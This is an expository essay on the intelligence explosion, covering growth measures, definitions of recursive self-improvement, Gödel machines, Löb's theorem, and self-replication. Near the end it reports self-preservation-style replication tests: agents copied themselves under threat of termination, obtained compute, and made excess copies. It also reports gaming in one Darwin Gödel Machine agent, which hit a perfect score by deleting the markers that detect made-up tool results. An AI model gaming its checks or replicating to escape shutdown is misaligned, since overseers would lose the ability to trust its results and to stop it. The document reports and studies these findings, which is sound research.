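Growth is exponential in the x column and linear in the log column, while in the last column it has nearly stopped by generation 10. The machines rank in the same order on all three scales, so no test of which machine is better could show that one scale is right and the others wrong.

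A finite-time blow-up is a little more robust. If x = 1/(1 − t), where t is the time in years, x becomes infinite after one year.

| Time (years) | x | log₂ x | 1 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6.6 | 0.99 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

Taking the logarithm of x makes the growth much slower, but the logarithm still becomes infinite on the same date because it has no upper limit either. The scale 1 − 1/x does have an upper limit, and on that scale the singularity becomes a steady climb to 1. A change of scale therefore preserves the infinity only if the new scale is also unbounded.

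Chalmers acknowledged that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails. The proportionality thesis is an example. Suppose that any system can build one with twice its own programming score. A system that scores 4 then builds one that scores 8, and a system that scores 2 builds one that scores 4. The better designer is twice as good as the other, and its creation is twice as good as the other's, so the thesis holds. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the designers score 2 and 1, and their creations score 3 and 2. The better designer is still twice as good, but its creation is only one and a half times as good, so the thesis fails for the same machines.

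He answered by allowing only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. Intuition may be good enough to place a human far above a mouse, but it helps much less in deciding whether the difference is a factor of ten or a million. A claim about exponential growth requires knowing the size of that difference.

Claims about order and time avoid the difficulty. If one laboratory takes a year to get from the level of model A to the level of model B, and another takes two, that is true on every scale. Superintelligence can also be defined by order alone. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a system that, across virtually all tasks, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010, since otherwise the experts could win by building a superintelligence first.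 The claim "A superintelligence will exist by 2040" could then turn out true or false without a unit of intelligence.

### Three measures in use

Effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues estimate to be growing about tenfold a year, has the most solid unit. It starts from a count of calculations, so "twice as much" and "exponential" have definite meanings. The adjustment for better algorithms is less solid, because it depends on the task used for the comparison, such as matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program of 2012. More importantly, effective compute is an input to capability, not a measure of it. Genewein and colleagues say that progress would be slow if each equal gain in capability required multiplying the previous compute, and exponential if capability grew in proportion to compute. Determining which is the case would require a unit of capability.

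METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an AI model on the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. After METR revised the test in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the current rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

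Hours are a real unit, so an exponential trend in hours is a meaningful finding about the length of tasks. But going from one hour to two isn't necessarily as big an improvement as going from one week to two.

The test is also running short of difficult tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a revision that enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* called for tasks of between 16 hours and five days. Without enough tasks that long, an estimated horizon of several days is mostly extrapolation.

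A horizon can even become infinite largely because of how it is defined. One variant defines it as the length of task up to which a model is at least as likely to succeed as a person. Suppose that a person and a model both complete a third of tasks that take about 1,000 minutes. Each time the task doubles in length, the person's odds of success fall by 29% and the model's by 34%. The model does better on shorter tasks, so its horizon is about 1,000 minutes. If the model improves so that its odds fall by only 32%, it completes 41% of the 1,000-minute tasks and its horizon jumps to a million minutes. If its odds fall by 29%, like the person's, it completes 50% of them and its horizon is infinite. A participant in the forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* thought it plausible that a horizon could become infinite in a finite time in this way. That would matter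 a great deal, because the model would have overtaken people at every length of task.

The broadest of the three measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one number per model. A single benchmark cannot track years of progress, because early models all score close to 0% and later ones close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which relates a model's index level to its expected score. It estimates all the curves and index levels together. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) is at 150.

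The index has no maximum, although no benchmark score can exceed 100%. The S-curves make this possible in much the same way as Hutter's chess formula does. On any one benchmark, a model that improves from 50% to 90% multiplies its odds of a right answer by nine, as does one that improves from 90% to 98.8%. The index therefore counts the two gains as equal.

By early August 2026, the highest score on Epoch AI's index was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The best score had risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a sevenfold yearly increase in the horizon. Progress in the same models is therefore linear on one measure and exponential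 on the other, just as the logarithm of a quantity grows linearly when the quantity grows exponentially. Fable 5 scores 8% higher than GPT-5 on the index, and its horizon by this conversion is more than five times as long, but neither figure measures how much more intelligent it is.

The index does support one claim about acceleration, which is that models with the new reasoning method improved faster than models without it, which had been gaining 6 points a year. The faster trend began at about the level the slower one had then reached, so the two rates can be compared at the same point on the scale, and no smooth change of scale could remove the difference. No measure of this kind can establish that the step from 150 to 160 was bigger than the step from 130 to 140.

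### One quantity or many

A more radical objection than the problems with the scale is that there is nothing for it to measure. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence is always tied to a situation. A human brain works well with a human body, in a human environment, among other people and the tools and knowledge they have accumulated. In an octopus's body on the sea floor, it might not survive for long. On this view, raising the intelligence of one brain or program cannot produce unlimited ability, because much of that ability comes from outside it.

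The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly worried that any measure people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. He also said that his argument works for machines with bodies and a culture of their own. This answers part of Chollet's case, but a machine that has to build up a culture may improve much more slowly than a program.

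Current models do have very uneven abilities. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI systems found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet in July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. The same month, Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) gave new results for the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete real freelance projects from start to finish in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The next table shows these results beside the same models' scores on Epoch AI's index.

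| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 16.1% |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on the index and behind it on the freelance work. The index gap is within the margin of error, so this is weak evidence of a reversal. Real reversals would be a more serious problem for treating intelligence as a single quantity than any problem of scale, because changing a measure's scale doesn't change the order of its scores. If one model is better at some tasks and another at others, there is no fact about which is more intelligent until somebody decides how much each task counts. The Legg-Hutter score gives more weight to simpler environments, which have no special connection with the tasks people need done.

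The best reply is that the feedback loop doesn't need general intelligence. It needs whatever abilities help to make better AI, such as programming, designing experiments and interpreting results. Chalmers had this in mind when he replaced intelligence with G, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes it measurable. He takes a fixed list of research tasks and tracks how the lowest cost of completing each one to a set standard changes over time. Progress is the weighted average of the logarithms of the factors by which these costs fall. If one of two equally important tasks becomes ten times cheaper and the other stays the same, the average is half the logarithm of ten, which is equivalent to both becoming about three times cheaper. Burtsev says that this is not a universal measure of intelligence.

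Burtsev's measure has a unit and works even when abilities are uneven. Its weakness is that it uses a fixed list of tasks. A task that nobody could complete at the start has no starting cost, so the measure leaves out the new abilities that would matter most in an intelligence explosion. The choice of weights is also still open to dispute.

An explosion in the ability to do AI research would change human affairs only if other abilities grew with it, or if the resulting machines could build systems that had those abilities. Chalmers considered the strength of the link between such abilities an open question, and called its possible failure a correlation obstacle. The freelance results suggest that abilities outside research do improve too, but lag behind. The best model's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about one project in six nine months later. A later section covers a formal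 model of narrow and broad capabilities.

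## How a system can improve itself, and what counts as the self

I. J. Good thought that a machine could improve either by building a successor or by upgrading itself. Researchers now call both processes recursive self-improvement, but they also use the term for much more modest things. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms that 28 publications since 1965 have used for this and related ideas, and finds that most appeared only once. METR (2026) found the definitions so different that it decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term.

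### Five definitions

The narrowest definition of recursive self-improvement, given by Yudkowsky in 2008, is an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Lermen points out in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that today's models are badly placed to do this, since they have no special insight into their own workings. AI companies instead plan to run large numbers of AI researchers that develop other AIs. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls this the easy kind of self-improvement. In the hard kind, an AI redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals.

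The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a different test in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), requiring that a system "gets better at getting better". Inventing a faster kind of memory counts, but buying more memory does not, because it leaves the system no better at finding improvements. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, fails the test. If it optimises its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds there would be nothing left to gain. Yampolskiy wanted gains that grow over time. He later noted, in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), that even shrinking gains can add up to an unlimited total, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... That series grows so slowly, however, that its first 12,000 terms add up to less than 10.

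Under Anthropic's definition, an AI counts as improving itself only if it builds its successor entirely on its own. Jack Clark, who wrote that definition with Marina Favaro, has elsewhere called it the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive at a compounding rate. A fully autonomous laboratory could still fail Yampolskiy's test. If each new model took longer to build than the last, the laboratory would not be improving its ability to improve, even with no people in it.

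For Genewein and colleagues, "self" means only that the process feeds on its own results. They distinguish three ways for this to happen:

- **Designs.** AI systems produce better code, model architectures or chips for the next generation.
- **Data.** AI systems produce tools, proofs or training examples that save later systems effort. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from games against itself, while its design stayed the same.
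- **Cooperation.** AI agents specialise, which frees up resources for more agents and further specialisation.

Human genes change slowly, so culture and cooperation account for most of the recent growth in human ability. AI designs are much quicker to edit, so changes to the design itself could matter more for machines.

Burtsev treats the whole research system, including its human researchers, laboratories and computers, as the unit that improves itself. Yampolskiy had also considered teams of people and AI, but he thought "self-improvement" was the wrong word for them because the people stay the same.

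| Definition | What the "self" is | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | One running program | It rewrites its own thinking algorithm | Not how current models improve |
| Yampolskiy | A line of programs, each replacing the last | Each is better at improving the next | Not shown over many generations |
| Anthropic | An AI system and its successor | AI does all the design and development | "Not there yet" in June |
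| Genewein and colleagues | Any process that feeds on its own results | A loop, with or without people in it | Already happening in weak forms |
| Burtsev | The whole research system, people included | Better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI | Happening, of uncertain strength |

Other researchers prefer a scale. In October 2026, Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reported on a Chinese proposal with five levels. People lead development at the lowest level, and AI systems do more of it as the levels rise.

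### Where the judgement comes from

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that the word "self" hides a problem, because an improvement loop needs a signal that separates better from worse, and something has to produce it. Models have recently improved a great deal at coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which lets developers reward whatever text led to a correct one. There is no such check for choosing a good research question. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which turns any sound into a howl. He also thinks a loop needs a variety of ideas, which the instances of a model lack because they share the same training.

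He cites an experiment in which researchers gave models the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The researchers then graded the results. The models could build the software for a study, but they used feedback poorly and did not abandon approaches that had obviously failed.

The structural definition deals with identity, since a loop can exist without any lasting self. But it doesn't supply a signal of whether a change is an improvement, and Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers. Nobody knows how to build a finite test of general ability above the human level, and without one, self-improvement could stall or even go backwards. Burtsev's definition includes human judgement in the system. That is a sensible way to study current AI research, but a loop that has to wait for human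 judgement can't run much faster than people can judge, whereas Good's intelligence explosion was supposed to leave people far behind.

The microphone comparison is too pessimistic where a reliable outside check exists. AlphaZero trained in an almost closed loop, and its play improved because the rules of chess and Go determine who won. Genewein and colleagues describe something similar for language models. Naive training on a model's own output can make the next model worse, but the output may become good training data if the model first uses more computation to improve it.

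### The Gödel machine

A system could, in principle, judge its own changes by proving that they are improvements. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on formulas that refer to themselves inspired it.

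The initial software consists of a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from a list of axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the rewards and costs, and whatever is known about the environment. The machine's goal is typically to maximise the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, from the present moment to a final time T:

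u = E[r(now) + ... + r(T)]

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher generates a candidate rewrite, which is itself a small program, together with an attempted proof.
2. It checks whether the proof establishes that running the rewrite now gives a higher u than leaving the code as it is.
3. If so, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher. If not, the search continues.

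Suppose a machine has a million steps left and earns one unit of reward every ten steps, for a total of 100,000. Installing a rewrite would take 100,000 steps, during which the machine would earn nothing, but it would then earn one unit every five steps, for a total of 180,000. But if the machine leaves its code alone, the searcher keeps running and might find an even better rewrite later, so waiting may earn more than 100,000. The machine therefore has to prove that switching now is better than waiting. Because of this requirement, Schmidhuber could show that any rewrite the machine makes is the best one available, relative to its axioms, its resources and its initial search method.

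This guarantee covers only what the machine can prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some improvements, however good they are. It also misses any whose proofs take too long to find. The method would not work for a language model as it stands, because a proof would have to derive the model's future success in the real world from billions of weights, and nobody can write down the axioms such a proof would need.

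### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A rewrite that replaces the proof searcher raises a further problem, because the new version will act on proofs that the old version has never seen. The old version cannot approve the new one's decisions one at a time, because if it could predict them all in detail, it would already be as intelligent as its successor. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the Vingean principle. The old version therefore needs a general reason to believe whatever the new version proves.

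Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013. In their setting, a parent program takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is good, meaning that it serves the parent's goal. The parent must decide whether to build a child program that follows the same rule and also uses T. The parent can rely on the child to do only what the child has proved to be good. To conclude that the child's actions really will be good, the parent needs to prove in T that if T proves an action good, then the action is good.

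Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this impossible in general. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. According to the theorem, T can prove "if □φ, then φ" only if it can already prove φ. The proof has four steps:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if □L, then φ". Logicians have standard methods for making sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
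2. If T proves L, then T can also prove □L by checking that proof. From L and □L together, T proves φ. T can follow this reasoning too, so it proves "if □L, then □φ".
3. Now suppose that T can prove "if □φ, then φ". Combining this with step 2 gives "if □L, then φ".
4. But that sentence is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. It can therefore prove □L, and by step 3 it can prove φ.

Since φ can be any statement, it can be "0 = 1". A system that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove that 0 = 1, which would make it useless. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that a proof system can trust itself only on statements it can already prove. So the parent cannot approve a child that reasons exactly as it does, or even give general approval to its own future decisions.

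One way out is to give the child a weaker system. T+1 is T with an added axiom that T is trustworthy, T+2 is T+1 with an added axiom that T+1 is trustworthy, and so on. A parent that uses T+100 can approve a child that uses T+99, but the line ends after 100 generations, and each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid this decline. The first is an endless sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next under a condition that it can confirm in every case but cannot prove in general. This construction requires a false belief, for instance that standard set theory contradicts itself. The second puts an unknown number k into the axioms, and the parent trusts the child for k more steps. Both constructions work mathematically, but neither is a realistic way for an AI to reason.

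Others have changed the logic or settled for weaker requirements. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) replaces truth with a weaker notion, "assertibility", and suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, on which much of game theory and computer science relies, become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid the problem. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin) would require every self-modification to come with its own proof, so that engineers can still prove things about a system that changes itself without needing a general trust in future proofs.

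Löb's theorem also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched first theorems about when such an agent would not want to modify itself. The simplest covers an agent that chooses in advance how to respond to every possible situation, when rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. It gains nothing from modifying itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour without the modification. But such an agent makes no later decisions, so the question of whether it trusts its future self doesn't arise. A second theorem covers an agent that decides case by case and assumes that its separate decisions never work against one another. Demski and colleagues admit that the result relies too heavily on this assumption.

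None of this prevents a system from improving by trial and error. Human engineers have never proved that their own reasoning is sound, and they still build better computers. The theorem limits how certain a system can be that its goals and reliability will survive a long series of rewrites, which matters more for safety than for speed.

### What computability and information theory rule out

Critics have also looked for a mathematical proof that self-improvement is impossible or very limited. One argument uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being intelligent. A system that searched through arbitrary programs for a better version of itself would therefore have no infallible test for one. But engineers do not need a test that works on every program. No program can determine for all others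 whether they ever stop running, yet it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and exits will stop. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly argues that undecidability is a fact about every possible verifier and does not settle how any particular system will behave.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that no improvement in performance can make undecidable problems decidable. Yampolskiy agreed but replied that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve them, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

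Matt Mahoney, whose work Yampolskiy summarises, made a different argument, based on information. He considered a program that writes an improved version of itself, which writes another, and so on with no outside input. The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reproduce it. The first version and the number n are enough to describe version n, since anyone can run the process n times. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so after a million generations the program's complexity has grown by only about 20 bits, less than it takes to store three letters of text.

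Mahoney's result is correct for a sealed system, but complexity, the length of a system's shortest description, is a poor measure of ability. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short training program can turn them into superhuman play by doing an enormous amount of calculation. That calculation adds almost nothing to the length of the shortest description, because the description can include the instruction to carry it out. Real AI systems also aren't sealed, since they take in new information from experiments, users and the internet. The argument does rule out a sealed program discovering facts about the outside world that do not follow from what it started with.

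Yampolskiy also tried a proof by contradiction. He supposed that a program cannot solve a certain problem, but then rewrites itself and solves it. Since the rewrite was part of the solution, he argued, the program could solve the problem all along. The same reasoning implies that a child who learns algebra at fourteen could already do it at four. The argument works only if what a system can do now is the same as what it could eventually become able to do, but an intelligence explosion is a claim about how quickly a system gets from one to the other.

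Yampolskiy's simplest worry, and perhaps the most serious, is that a system might need more intelligence to understand itself than it has, as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. The gap could widen as the system grows more complex. No one has proved this. Trial and error partly avoids the problem, since a system can test a change without understanding why it works.

### Systems that rewrite parts of themselves

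The systems people have built use testing instead of proof. The next table covers two systems from 2025 and two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The software around a language model | The model's weights, the tests, and the rules for selecting versions | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench; 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot |
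| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, including some used to train its own language models | The models' weights during a run, and the scoring program | A key training operation 23% faster; total training time down 1% |
| Claude optimising training code | Code that trains a small AI model | The goal, the correctness checks, and Claude's weights | About 3 times faster in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 |
| Claude agents on a safety problem | Hypotheses, experiments and methods | The problem, the scoring rubric, and Claude's weights | 97% of the possible improvement, against 23% for two people |

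The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that edits its own code but drops the requirement of proof. It is a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The system keeps an archive of versions of this software. In each round it picks one, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version examines a record of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Weak versions stay too, because later improvements may build on them.

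Zhang and colleagues ran this process for 80 rounds. The agents gave themselves better tools for editing files, and learned to produce several solutions and pick the best. Results were worse when the original agent made all the changes, which is real evidence that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. However, this evidence comes from only one short run. Anthropic reports that ordinary new models have since come close to 100% on SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software. Better weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change, therefore raised scores much further than its rewriting did. The process also depends on tests that agents can't cheat. In one experiment, the developers scored agents on whether they stopped making up the results of software tools, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect made-up results.

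AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, needs a person to supply a starting program and a second program that scores the results. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests them, and the best versions go into a database from which the models draw examples for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. It also sped up part of the training of the Gemini models, so it helps improve the models it relies on. This effect is weak so far, since it would take about 110 separate 1% savings to match a typical year's gain in algorithmic efficiency.

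In the experiments from 2026, AI does more of the research. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In under a year, the speed-up Claude achieved rose from 3 times to 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude has become much better at this kind of work, but the improvement came from new models that Anthropic trained, not from Claude using its own speed-ups to improve itself.

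In the safety experiment, Claude agents worked on the open question of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of compute. That is about ten times as many hours as the two people probably worked, although the agents' hours were cheap. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

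In all four cases people chose the goal and the way to measure success. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of self-improving agents, whose improvement processes are often rigid and carry over badly to new kinds of task. It argues that an agent must learn to assess and change how it learns.

### Klainerman's objection

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI systems can improve parts of the machinery with which they learn, but argues that this is radically different from a process that sustains itself. He compares it with attempts to create life in the laboratory. Chemists can make many of a cell's components, but nobody has assembled them into a system that maintains and copies itself. Reactions that work separately can fail in the same test tube. Similarly, better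 code, data and chips may not combine into a loop that runs without people.

Klainerman adds that today's AI improves only against objectives that people supply. Training reduces a loss function, a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are, and he asks what the loss function would be for discovering calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics. He also distinguishes solving a hard problem from explaining the answer. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but Évariste Galois explained why, with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI may solve more and more problems as Abel did without ever producing a theory like Galois's.

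The first part of the objection is right about every published system. His comparison with life is weaker. People already keep the whole process of AI research running, and AI can take over their tasks one at a time, whereas chemists have no half-living cell to start from.

The second part requires too much. Evolution had no loss function for calculus either, but selection for survival and reproduction produced brains that later invented it. Optimizing for an objective can therefore produce new concepts that the objective doesn't specify, if it is broad enough and the concepts help to meet it. This doesn't show that current training is such a process. Genewein and colleagues, who share some of Klainerman's doubt, think it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. AI systems may need to learn directly from experiments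 to form new concepts, in which case the speed of physical processes would limit them.

Anthropic replies that AI research rarely needs insights like Galois's. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Automating that work would speed up research even if people still had to supply every deep idea, but the work people still did would limit the speedup. If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time and everything else became instantaneous, research would go at most 20 times faster.

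Going beyond that would require machines to choose directions too, and the evidence that they can is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the human's. It preferred the model's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The models had improved at a skill that has no simple loss function, but the test covered only short decisions within projects that people had already chosen. It also used only moments when people had chosen badly, so it does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In the experiment that Salvaggio cites, agents had to plan and carry out whole studies, and they failed.

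## Self-replication in software and in machinery

An improved design has little effect on the world until there are many copies of it. Copying an AI model is easy today because people supply the computers. A process that far outpaced people would also need machines that could make computers, power stations and factories. John von Neumann, the mathematician whose obituary introduced the word "singularity", worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself.

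### Von Neumann's automaton

There are two old reasons to doubt that a machine could copy itself. The first is that machines are usually more complicated than their products, as a machine tool is more complicated than the screws it makes. The second is that a machine seems to need a complete plan of whatever it builds. To copy itself, it would need a plan of itself, and if that plan is part of the machine, it has to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

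Von Neumann answered both doubts in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He imagined a machine surrounded by an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and "muscles" that contract. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, divide his machine into four components:

- a constructor, which builds any machine from a description of it;
- a copier, which duplicates a description;
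- a controller, which switches the other two on and off;
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

To reproduce the machine, the controller first has the copier duplicate the description. It then has the constructor follow the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, it attaches the duplicate to the new machine, which it releases.

The machine uses the same description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a pattern to copy. The copier works like a photocopier, which can reproduce a page of instructions without following them, so the description doesn't need to describe itself and the endless series of plans never starts. Living cells do the same with DNA. Freitas and Merkle note that ribosomes and their supporting machinery act as the constructor, and an enzyme called DNA polymerase acts as the copier. Von Neumann gave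 his lectures several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

He also thought that machines could go beyond copying. Living things have produced more complicated descendants over time, whereas factories seem to produce only things simpler than themselves. Von Neumann concluded that there is a threshold of complexity, which he measured by how difficult a machine's tasks are. A machine below the threshold can build only machines less capable than itself, but one above it can build machines as complex as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the smallest machine above the threshold would have millions of parts. He made this argument 16 years before Good's article on the intelligence explosion, but gave no reason to expect the process to be fast.

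Von Neumann never defined complexity precisely. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* defines it by giving every machine a "generation rank", and proves that a line of descendants can avoid degenerating only if its first member's rank reaches a certain threshold. The paper also derives the minimum length of description such a machine needs.

Copying alone is much easier. Von Neumann considered the way crystals copy their own structure trivial, according to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*. He wanted machines that could evolve. Christopher Langton later showed that a machine can reproduce without being able to build every other kind of machine (Pesavento, 1995, *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*).

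Von Neumann's design adds inheritance. The description can also cover an extra device, which the machine builds along with each copy of itself. If the description of this device changes at random, the offspring and all their descendants will inherit the change. Random changes to the description of the constructor, copier or controller will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

Von Neumann's design did not account for where the parts come from. *From Idea to Reality*, a history, recounts that he knew his result depended on choosing parts "neither too large nor too small". Parts as complex as living organisms would leave nothing to explain, while single atoms would make the problem unmanageable. He admitted that taking the parts as given threw out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half.

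### Copying up to the supply of chips

An AI model fits von Neumann's scheme well. The weights are the description, an ordinary file command is the copier, and the software that loads the weights onto chips is the constructor. The chips correspond to his parts, except that their supply is limited.

Suppose that every instance of a model can make and start another in ten minutes, and that there are enough chips for a million instances.

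| Time | Instances with unlimited chips | Instances with chips for one million |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 64 | 64 |
| 2 hours | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 3 hours | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | 1,048,576 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 hours | 16,777,216 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 day | 2 × 10⁴³ | 1,000,000 |

Copying fills the available chips in an afternoon, after which the number of instances can grow only as fast as the stock of computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper chips and rising investment multiply that stock by about 3.75 a year, so it doubles roughly every six months. Better algorithms shorten the effective doubling time to less than four months. Once the chips are full, the doubling time for instances therefore rises from ten minutes to several months. Genewein and colleagues also point out that more advanced models may need much more compute per instance,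 which would lengthen it further.

Sandberg notes that Solomonoff expected copying to make up for the high cost of training the first machine. If training costs $1 billion and the operator runs a million instances, the training cost is $1,000 per instance. Each human worker has to be educated separately, which takes about 20 years.

### Can AI agents copy themselves?

In a data centre, people act as the controller by deciding when to start another instance and paying for it. Several research groups have tested whether an AI agent could take over that role.

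In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents based on two openly available models had made working copies of themselves, Meta's in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The researchers called this crossing a "red line". But the agents ran on computers that already held their weights, so the tests left out most of what makes replication hard in practice, including obtaining the weights and finding another computer to run them.

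RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of the process. It tests whether a model can obtain weights and compute, install a copy, and keep it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at early stages, such as obtaining money and compute, and struggled to install copies and keep them running.

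A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages in a row would pass all four about 13% of the time, so a 60% score on separate tasks can overstate its chance of completing the whole sequence. AISI also warned that its tasks were simplified and that a real system would have to avoid detection throughout, and it considered success under real conditions unlikely.

Two reports from 2026 tested longer sequences. In one, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an agent had to keep a service running under repeated threats of termination. An Alibaba model copied itself in 80% of runs and a Mistral model in 100%, but neither ever completed the final step of moving the service to safety. A preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed that step in 20% of runs, and in 80% it made more than three copies, which the report counts as overuse. The instructions had made continuous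 service the agent's primary mission, and extra copies are an obvious, if clumsy, way to pursue it. The report calls this behaviour alarming, but it is better evidence of poor judgement about how many copies to make than of a wish to survive.

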